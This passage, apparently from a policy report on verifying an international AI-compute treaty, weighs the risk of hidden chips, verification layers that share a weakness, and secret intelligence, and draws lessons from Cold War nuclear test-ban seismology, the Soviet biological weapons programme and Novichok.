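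The Oxford group gives spying a smaller role than MIRI does. States can use it to learn broad facts about a rival's activity, such as how many chips or power stations it is buying, but it can't reliably show what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked and trusted. The researchers expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

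MIRI's proposal would give the United States and China separate verification programmes, each built on the country's existing intelligence services. An international technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, which would not have to share as much in return. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to insist on reaching their own conclusions, and think a new international agency could not match their abilities. This is realistic, but it leaves every other member dependent on two governments that may disagree and may not explain why.

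A company's secret method for building AI with less computing could weaken all these schemes. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do three years from now what 27,000 can do today. The draft treaty restricts research partly to stop this trend. If a company had already found such a method in secret, the treaty's limits would be too high from the day it took effect.

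### When a state can't show its evidence

An agency may discover a breach but be unable to prove it to anyone else. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted telephone call that a Chinese military site contains 5,000 undeclared AI chips. Under MIRI's draft, American officials could ask China to explain, and China would have five days to answer. If the officials mentioned the call, China would stop using that line. Even if they mentioned only the site, Chinese investigators could look for everyone who had known about it.

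The officials could also request an inspection. The inspected country must give access within 24 hours, but the request needs "credible information" and the agreement of every member of the treaty's council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. American officials would therefore have to persuade the government they were accusing. A refusal would look suspicious, though an honest government might refuse to protect an unrelated military secret. The Americans could request several inspections at once to disguise which site they knew about, but the draft allows only 20 a year in each country.

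Secrecy therefore reduces the number of breaches that treaty members can address together. Suppose American agencies detect 70% of Chinese breaches but can show usable evidence for only half of those, so other members see proof of 35%. The United States can still respond on its own to the other breaches it detected, for example by quietly restarting the work that the treaty forbids. The treaty could then collapse without most members learning why.

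Baker and colleagues suggest that a country without strong intelligence services might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has a strong interest in doing so. But that interest doesn't guarantee an honest report. The United States might stay silent to protect an informant, or exaggerate a weak case to justify leaving the treaty. MIRI recommends the rule that an agency sharing information decides who else may see it. Agencies would probably share more under this rule, but it could stop the technical body from showing the evidence to the members it wants to convince.

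The problem is most serious if a state uses force. MIRI's draft allows sabotage or military strikes against a dangerous AI project as a last resort. The attacking state must publicly identify its target and explain its purpose as soon as security permits, but it doesn't have to reveal how it learned about the project. Other governments would have to judge whether the strike was justified, perhaps without seeing the best evidence for it.

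### When several checks share one weakness

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". If they are, each added layer makes a breach much harder to hide. Nobody has measured how often the layers miss a breach, but suppose three technical layers each miss one with probability 0.2. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%.

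Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the violator has a secret method that defeats all three. In the other 90% of cases, they all miss the breach with probability 0.008, as before. The total probability of missing the breach is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107, about thirteen times higher. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for one shared reason.

The total barely changes if the original 0.2 already includes the secret method. Each layer then misses only about 11% of breaches when the violator has no such method, and the total is 0.101.

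The three technical layers all need secure hardware and software for recording or analysing evidence, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of their methods share security problems. The layers also depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are, since a meter in one building provides no information about chips in another.

The table shows how the chance of missing a breach changes with the chance of a secret method. It also compares two possible additions. One is a fourth technical layer that misses 20% of breaches but fails against the same secret method. The other is a weaker check of a different kind, such as a whistleblower programme, which misses half of all breaches but is unaffected by the method.

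| Chance that the violator has a secret method | Three technical layers all miss | With a fourth technical layer | With a different kind of layer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 25.2% |

If no secret method exists, a fourth technical layer is a better addition than the whistleblower programme. If the chance that one exists is above about 0.5%, the programme is better, even though it misses more breaches than any of the technical layers. At 10%, the programme halves the risk, while the extra technical layer barely reduces it.

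Outsiders cannot measure the percentage in the first column. They can attack the equipment themselves and may find a shared weakness, but if they find none, they still won't know whether the right figure is 1% or 20%. An agency may know more about its own methods, but it can't be sure what its rival has. The figure also depends on whether the violator is willing to use a method it has, since a state might save its best technique for a war rather than risk revealing it to treaty inspectors.

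The table also treats the whistleblower programme as more independent than it would realistically be. A state that can keep a technical method secret is probably good at keeping its employees quiet. Suppose the programme misses 80% of breaches when the violator has the method and 50% otherwise. The overall chance of a miss at the 10% level is then 8.4%, which is lower than the 10.7% without the programme but much higher than the 5.4% with a fully independent one. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying could also all fail together against a state with excellent internal security.

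The layers can also strengthen one another. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. A state that altered its chips to deceive inspectors would therefore create new potential whistleblowers, a benefit the simple calculation leaves out.

### Rejecting checks that are good enough

Designers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting useful checks because a state might have an unknown way around them. The committee that rejected the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck may have made a similar mistake.

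In the example with a 10% chance of a secret method, the three technical layers still catch 89% of breaches. If a negotiator rejects them for fear of such a method and relies on a separate check that catches only half of breaches, the chance of missing a breach is 50%. Using the layers and the check together would keep it near 5%. Even if the chance of a secret method were 50%, adding the technical layers would halve the number of breaches that the check alone would miss.

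A government with a secret method of evading verification also can't know whether its rival has discovered it, or whether an employee will report the project. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the tests confidential so that violators have to worry about checks they have never seen. A method may also hide too little to matter, such as ten chips for a day when the treaty concerns thousands of chips running for months.

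These arguments support using imperfect checks, but not trusting them completely. If a government cut its intelligence work because the meters showed nothing unusual, it could end up worse informed than it was without them.

The acceptable level of risk depends on the rule. If a treaty only requires companies to disclose how much computing they use, missing one breach in ten would do limited damage. MIRI's researchers believe that a single secret project could lead to human extinction, so they would find the same miss rate alarming. Their draft would require owners to switch off AI chips whenever the technical body decides that its checks give too little assurance. A vague suspicion about an unknown method could then shut down harmless hospital software along with a dangerous training run.

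Yet even MIRI doesn't demand certainty. Scher and colleagues considered the option of destroying all AI chips, which would make a secret project much slower and easier to notice. They decided the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the chips, because they thought inspectors could track them and verify their use. That judgement depends partly on what intelligence agencies can find and what rival states can hide, and MIRI's researchers made it without seeing the classified evidence on either.

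## What happened when earlier arms control rested on partial knowledge?

States have negotiated over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons while important evidence was missing or secret. Much of it has since come out, so we can see where the negotiators went wrong and how much secrecy was to blame.

### The 1958 plan for a nuclear test ban

In July and August 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to work out how states could check a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air or the sea can be detected by their sound waves and, in the air, by radioactive debris. A deep underground test sends out only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the experts had data from just one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier,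 a 1.7-kiloton test (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) in Nevada the previous September.

The experts relied on one method to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves down at some stations. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that catching 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a compromise proposed by William Penney of Britain, with 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. Penney thought the network would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to look into the remaining 20 to 100 events a year.

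The plan began to fail within months. In October 1958 the United States ran another series of tests in Nevada, Hardtack II, two of which gave useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded that Rainier had produced misleadingly strong readings and that the planned network would work reliably only down to about 20 kilotons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions, up from an earlier estimate of 20 to 100. The Soviet negotiators refused to consider the data because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer agreed in Geneva.

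Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, worked out how a country could cheat by muffling a test. A bomb in a tight hole crushes the rock around it, but in a large enough cavity the pressure spreads over a much bigger wall, the rock springs back, and far less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory in Geneva, said the Russians seemed stunned that anyone would think them capable of cheating on such a scale.

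Better access to secrets would not have prevented these surprises, because nobody, with or without a clearance, had enough explosions to study. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists members of a panel that advised the National Security Council on a test ban in 1958, including staff from the weapons laboratories, the CIA and the Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests. The CIA member was Herbert Scoville, and the agency released his account of the Geneva talks, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, in 1993. Some insiders had also seen the danger of concealment early. While Rainier was still the only American test of its kind, Brown and Bethe warned that complete containment might be "the most effective method of concealing the existence of tests".

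The pessimism of 1959 turned out to be more mistaken than the optimism of 1958. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions would occur in the Soviet Union and China each year. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes and too weak a network. Researchers had also found a better way to identify explosions. An earthquake's surface waves are typically five to ten times stronger than those of an explosion whose other waves are the same size.

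Muffling also proved harder than early calculations suggested. Later estimates were that it reduced slow vibrations by a factor of about 70 and fast ones by a factor of only 7 to 10. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging.

These discoveries came too late for the negotiations. In the winter of 1962–63, the Americans asked for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. Neither side gave way, and the treaty they signed in 1963 still allowed underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales judge that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have been about ten times more sensitive than the United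 States was demanding at the time.

Even a better forecast might not have produced a full ban. The Soviet Union saw inspections as spying, and Edward Teller and other American weapons scientists wanted to keep testing. Many senators also opposed the ban, so President Kennedy would have struggled to get the two-thirds majority he needed.

In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of conventional explosive in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported that it shook the ground as much as a five-kiloton test under Nevada conditions. Nobody followed up the report, and Latter said he did not accept it because the Russians had given no confirming details. The claim was probably right, and the difference between American and Soviet rock that explained it caused the next dispute.

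### Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they had observed the limit since 31 March 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismometers all over the world pick up explosions that large, so the two sides argued about the size of Soviet tests rather than whether they had happened.

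To estimate the size, seismologists measure the magnitude, m, from the first waves to arrive. They convert it into the yield, Y, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Richards and Zavales give these published formulas for the two countries' main test sites:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Soviet site in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) = 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula by mistake gets log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, or a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a legal test appears to be about three times the limit. With the National Academies' slightly different formulas, the same mistake gives about 420 kilotons.

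The mistake comes from a difference in the rock deep under the two sites. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through. American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

Analysts can allow for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount, called the bias, from the Soviet magnitude. In 1977 the panel advising the Air Force's monitoring service accepted the need for this correction. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 and argue for about 0.45. The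 formulas above show how much the choice of correction affects the estimated yield.

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official correction | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

Even with the official correction, a legal test appeared to be far over the limit. In 1980, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that a Soviet test in September had a yield of between 320 and 640 kilotons and had broken the treaty. From the early 1980s until 1988, the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

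### How the seismologists found the error

Jack Evernden, who worked for the US Geological Survey, had helped to demonstrate the bias in the early 1970s. The Defense Department had cleared that work for publication, so the essential science was never secret. Evernden and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst, set out several independent checks.

One check used surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada barely weakens. For 33 Soviet tests, surface waves gave yields a third to a quarter of those from the Nevada formula. Another used arrival times, because hot rock slows the waves as well as weakening them. For decades, the Soviet Union had published arrival times from a station near its test site, and these gave a bias of 0.45.

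Evernden and Marsh also compared the American and Soviet testing programmes. The US government kept most of its own yields secret but announced how deep it had buried nearly every bomb. Using the tests with public yields, they found that the depth was usually about 450 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, so a bomb buried at 2,400 feet was likely to be about 150 kilotons. When they corrected for a bias of 0.45, the early Soviet programme looked much like the early American one, whereas without the correction the Soviets seemed to have skipped the small tests that weapons designers need most.

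Their own formulas still put the largest Soviet tests since 1978 at an average of about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought a small error in the formulas was more likely than cheating, and saw no military advantage in testing at the higher yield. The treaty also excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

Some experts with security clearances did not support the charge either. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had found no evidence of Soviet cheating, and its director told Congress so in 1985. The government classified the exact numbers in its formula, so outsiders could not check its arithmetic directly. It also cut words from the congressional testimony of Paul Richards, a Columbia University geophysicist, before releasing it. Evernden and Marsh printed the passage with their guesses at the missing words.

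Officials made the error worse by misusing the uncertainty in the measurements. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or below, and it was just as likely to read 600 or more. The chance that two such tests would both read 150 or below was less than one in 1,600.

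Seismologists could also have reduced the random error by combining methods. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z, so three methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. But averaging many readings of the same kind could not remove the bias, because every reading contained the same mistake. Several layers of AI verification could similarly share a weakness.

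### What the 1988 experiment settled

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Reagan administration wanted to rely on a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

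Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, cites a newspaper report that the American team measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team at 122. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated 118 kilotons using four seismic stations up to 750 kilometres away. Seismologists now had an on-site measurement of a Soviet explosion by outsiders, and it fitted the formulas that Sykes and his colleagues had been using.

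The American explosion was more embarrassing for Washington. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. American officials had dismissed that kind of instrument. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit, and it probably was, because the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's normal error.

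The experiment showed that seismologists could measure Soviet tests well from a distance once they had calibrated the site. It did not measure any of the earlier tests that Washington had complained about, but seismologists could then recalculate the size of those tests. Sykes used two kinds of seismic wave and found that the largest explosion at the site was 193 kilotons, in July 1973, before the treaty existed. In 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge to say that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

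Even then, the official results of the experiment remained classified. Both governments already had them, so the secrecy kept nothing from the Soviet Union. According to van der Vink and Paine, Soviet officials had agreed to publication, but the United States refused. Civilian groups sued for the data, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons used doubts about verification to hold off a complete ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that they hoped to divert attention from the test-ban campaign. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan for 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. But a private American group had begun recording near the Soviet test site in 1986.

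Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had joined the lawsuit. Another article, *Lies that stopped a test ban*, goes further and says that officials knew the charges were false from the start. Caution could explain the panel's choice in 1977, but it is a much less convincing explanation for charges that officials were still making in 1988. *Test ban compliance* takes the opposing view that distant seismometers were too inaccurate to verify the treaty. That was a reasonable worry about a site nobody had calibrated, but the treaty required the two sides to exchange calibration data once they ratified it, and the United States had not ratified it.

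A similar problem affects current accusations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a 2022 State Department report that says Russia has at times carried out forbidden small nuclear tests. The report refers readers to a classified annex and adds that the United States does not know how many such tests, if any, Russia conducted in 2019. Evernden and Marsh could repeat the government's calculation for Soviet tests in the 1980s, but outsiders cannot do so here because very small explosions may leave no signal they can detect.

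### The biological weapons programme nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American negotiators accepted this partly because President Nixon had already ended the country's offensive programme and his advisers thought germ weapons had so little military value that a country would not gain much by cheating.

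Soviet leaders saw more value in these weapons. Around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, they were expanding their programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. This deception may have unintentionally encouraged the Soviet programme, though its influence on Soviet decisions is uncertain.

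The best early evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1988, Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson heard the Soviet explanation from Soviet doctors and found it plausible. He and his colleagues couldn't visit the city until the 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

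Western governments learned the scale of the programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested privately to the Soviet government, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four sites. The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Routine inspections might therefore have raised suspicions earlier, but they would not necessarily have produced proof.

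The Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention long before Pasechnik defected. Its message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987) repeated an earlier finding that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and had "likely" violated the 150-kiloton limit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* also listed both charges. The government was at least right to be more confident in the first charge, which was correct, than in the second, which was almost certainly wrong.

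The US claim about Soviet toxin weapons was less well supported than the one about biological weapons. In December 1985 *NSDD 202*, a presidential directive, stated that the Soviet Union had gained militarily in both areas by cheating. Part of the public case for the toxin claim concerned "yellow rain", a supposed toxin attack in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots contained pollen and were probably bee droppings, and later laboratory work failed to confirm the toxin.

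All these charges depended partly on classified evidence, and outsiders had no good way to tell the strong ones from the weak. A scientist who had found the mistakes about nuclear tests and yellow rain had good reason to doubt the government about biological weapons too, but that charge was correct, and it concerned the most dangerous violation.

### The nerve agents missing from the lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has three lists of chemicals. Members must declare what they hold of the most dangerous ones and open the sites to inspectors. The treaty also bans any unlisted poison, such as a nerve agent, that a state intends to use as a weapon, but routine declarations do not cover unlisted poisons in the same way.

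Soviet chemists developed a new family of nerve agents, known as Novichok, in the 1970s and 1980s. The outside world learned of them from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main research institute in Moscow. One of his jobs was to make sure foreign spies could not detect traces of the institute's work. In September 1992, shortly before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described the secret programme in the newspaper *Moscow News*. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov and put him on trial for revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994.

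The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists left out the Novichok agents. According to German press reports, Germany's intelligence service obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s and shared what it learned with close allies. In 2013, the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, wrote that they had too little information to say whether Novichok agents existed, although some member governments could have told them. Leaked American cables from 2009 show that the State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's memoir and to say they were unfamiliar with the subject.

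In September 2017 the organisation confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In November 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to the strictest list, the first time they had changed the lists.

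The new entries were still incomplete. In 2020 the organisation found that a nerve agent of the same general type had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but that chemical was not on the list.

Western governments had a serious reason to stay silent, because listing a chemical required them to publish a description of it, which might help a terrorist group or another state. But their silence also meant that fewer laboratories and hospitals could prepare for a poisoning, and that Russia faced no awkward questions about agents missing from its declarations. The argument for silence was weaker by 2009, because Mirzayanov's memoir had already made technical details public.

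### How much harm did secrecy do?

One way to judge is to imagine that the governments monitoring each treaty had released everything they knew.

| Case | Main cause of the harm | What disclosure would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 test-ban plan | Thin science, then politics | Little, because nobody had enough data |
| 150-kiloton limit | A bad correction that suited opponents of a test ban | Outsiders could have exposed the error sooner |
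| Biological weapons | Soviet bad faith and a treaty without inspectors | The public would have believed the charge sooner, at some risk to the sources |
| Novichok | Soviet and Russian bad faith | Earlier listing and better medical preparation, but wider knowledge of the agents |

By this measure, Western secrecy was not the main cause of harm in any of the four cases. It did the most avoidable damage in the dispute over nuclear tests, where it kept an American calculation from other Americans. Soviet secrecy did far more harm in the biological weapons case because the whole violation depended on it, and reforming Western classification rules could not have removed it.

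These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often partial knowledge ruins a treaty. The 1963 treaty is a counterexample. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It had no verification system because the negotiators assumed that states could detect violations with their own instruments. The negotiators did not need complete knowledge because the banned tests were hard to hide.

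### Is AI too different for the comparison?

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, argue that past arms control is instructive but a poor template for AI, mainly because companies control the technology. Governments had always owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated about, but in 2024 they had not seriously studied how an enemy might use advanced AI against them. The paper also notes that successful treaties required each side to understand what the other needed for its security, and both to agree that verification was practical. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the 1963 treaty after eighteen years, and only once their most dangerous confrontation had passed.

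They find the records of the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging and prefer to start with a small group of allies. They think a group of suppliers might also work, because a few countries dominate the supply of advanced chips outside China. Such a group would avoid some difficulties of a universal treaty, but it would not show the allies what China was doing.

The US government has tested frontier models in secret since 2026, so it knows more about the threat than it did when Zelikow and colleagues wrote. But companies still control the technology, which leaves a gap in the government's knowledge that negotiators of the older treaties mostly didn't face. In 1974 American negotiators could ask their own weapons laboratories what a 150-kiloton limit would prevent. To learn what a limit on AI training would prevent, negotiators may need information that a company keeps as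 a trade secret.

Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors could use neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable signal, because a model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave. This is a strong objection to treaties about what a model will do, but a weaker one to limits on computing, which the article suggests as a starting point because chips and electricity leave traces that inspectors can measure.

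The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit shows that recording a physical signal may not be enough to verify compliance. Everyone could record the Soviet explosions, but the two sides disagreed about how to convert a seismic magnitude into a yield. Inspectors who estimate computing from a data centre's power use would face a similar problem. Seismologists could take years to correct their conversion because the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same. Chips and software keep changing, so AI inspectors would have to keep recalibrating theirs, with help from the companies they were checking.

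## How can people without full access design a sound treaty?

Negotiators have found several ways to work without seeing secret information. Governments have asked scientists with security clearances to study the evidence and publish a conclusion. Private groups have taken their own measurements, and weapons laboratories have built equipment that reports a result without revealing the data behind it. Designers of an AI treaty could adapt most of these methods, though each has gaps.

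### Asking scientists with clearances

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960. In 1995 it considered whether the United States could keep its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without exploding any. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired the study, and four of its 14 authors had spent long careers in the weapons laboratories. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) examines the evidence on how each type of weapon performs and whether small underground tests would add much to it. The government cleared an unclassified summary for release on 4 August. A week later President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on every nuclear test explosion, however small.

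The public summary gave the president support from people who had read the classified evidence, but readers without clearances could not fully follow its reasoning. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, Drell had stood by the opposite conclusion as recently as 1992, and it was unclear why he had changed his mind. He might have seen new classified data or answered a slightly different question. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, so the panel's verdict had not settled the argument.

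The sponsor's choice of question also matters. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) criticised an earlier JASON study of the research programme meant to replace testing. The Energy Department had not asked the panel which projects were essential or whether their benefits justified their costs. Mello also thought the panel was not independent, because Drell and many other members had close ties to the department.

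An AI panel could have the same problem. Suppose officials ask it whether American intelligence can find a Chinese data centre with 10,000 chips. The panel might truthfully answer yes, while knowing that China could hide five centres with 2,000 chips each. Outsiders could reduce this risk by helping to write the questions, and the panel could publish the exact questions and any dissenting votes. Neither step would reveal how the agencies find data centres.

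### The private seismic stations

In the mid-1980s Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was trying to count secret American nuclear tests. A weapons scientist had published a graph about muffled explosions, deliberately making it less accurate to protect secrets. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran recalled using the graph to work out the number anyway. He also realised that anyone could detect small tests from outside the Nevada site. He doubted that anybody would pay to monitor only the United States, and a colleague suggested monitoring the Soviet Union as well.

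On 28 May 1986, the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The first station in Kazakhstan opened on 9 July. Cochran remembers that his Soviet partner, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, took a risk by inviting the Americans and never got all the permissions he needed. But *On building seismic stations* (1986), a decision by the Soviet leadership, shows that the government formally backed the project on the day that station opened.

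To get the equipment out of Moscow, Cochran had signed a memorandum saying that the research did not require recording nuclear tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every explosion and sealed the instruments. The staff then had trouble getting back to switch them on. Cochran (1987) admitted in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the stations had been off for about half of the first two months.

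They could still help settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. A seismic wave loses the same share of its strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. The US government knew the size of its own tests, so the strength of their waves in Kazakhstan showed how much the rock along the path had weakened them. Seismologists could then apply that correction to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Cochran reported that the early data fitted Soviet compliance. The stations could also monitor for unannounced explosions, which was their main purpose. As a side effect of the Soviet rule, the NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests.

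The Reagan administration caused the project more trouble at home than Soviet officials did in Kazakhstan. It would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the on-site measuring method it favoured. If they declined, their visas lasted seven days. The two teams had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

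The project achieved a lot for its size. Its first year cost $2.4 million, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), which also credited it with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year. Negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. In later trials with chemical explosives, the scientists could measure high-frequency waves at least 400 miles away in Kazakhstan but only about 250 miles away in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. Monitoring would therefore have been harder for the Soviets in Nevada than for the Americans in Kazakhstan.

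From 1988 the US government paid for the American side of the work. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told a Senate committee that four stations were running and many more were planned. The stations recorded a type of wave that fades over long distances, which cut the uncertainty in a Soviet test's size to about 15%. He said that building the network and running it for a year cost a fraction of one CORRTEX measurement. Cochran was campaigning for a test ban, but his opponents could check the stations' recordings, unlike a classified estimate.

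Cochran and Velikhov next tested detectors near nuclear warheads on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Someone had told Velikhov that one instrument could detect a warhead from a mile away, but American and Soviet scientists had already calculated that it could not. In the 1989 trials, a Soviet helicopter flying beside the ship detected the warheads' plutonium, but its crew could not necessarily count the warheads. Independent measurement can therefore correct exaggerated claims about what verification can detect, as well as exaggerated charges of cheating.

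A similar AI project could put identical power meters and network taps in one American and one Chinese data centre, both running harmless work that the two research teams had chosen together. Either government could insist on switching the equipment off before a secret job. The teams would still learn how well the readings matched known work, and both countries could publish the data. The teams would learn nothing about undeclared data centres.

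### Equipment that gives only a yes or no

Inspectors often need to measure something that its owner must keep secret. With an information barrier, a sealed device takes the measurement and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, began building an information barrier together in 2007. The device measures gamma rays from a piece of plutonium, calculates the ratio of two forms of the metal, and reports only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The engineers then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They used ordinary commercial parts so that both sides could examine the device, but stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult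 to use in a real inspection.

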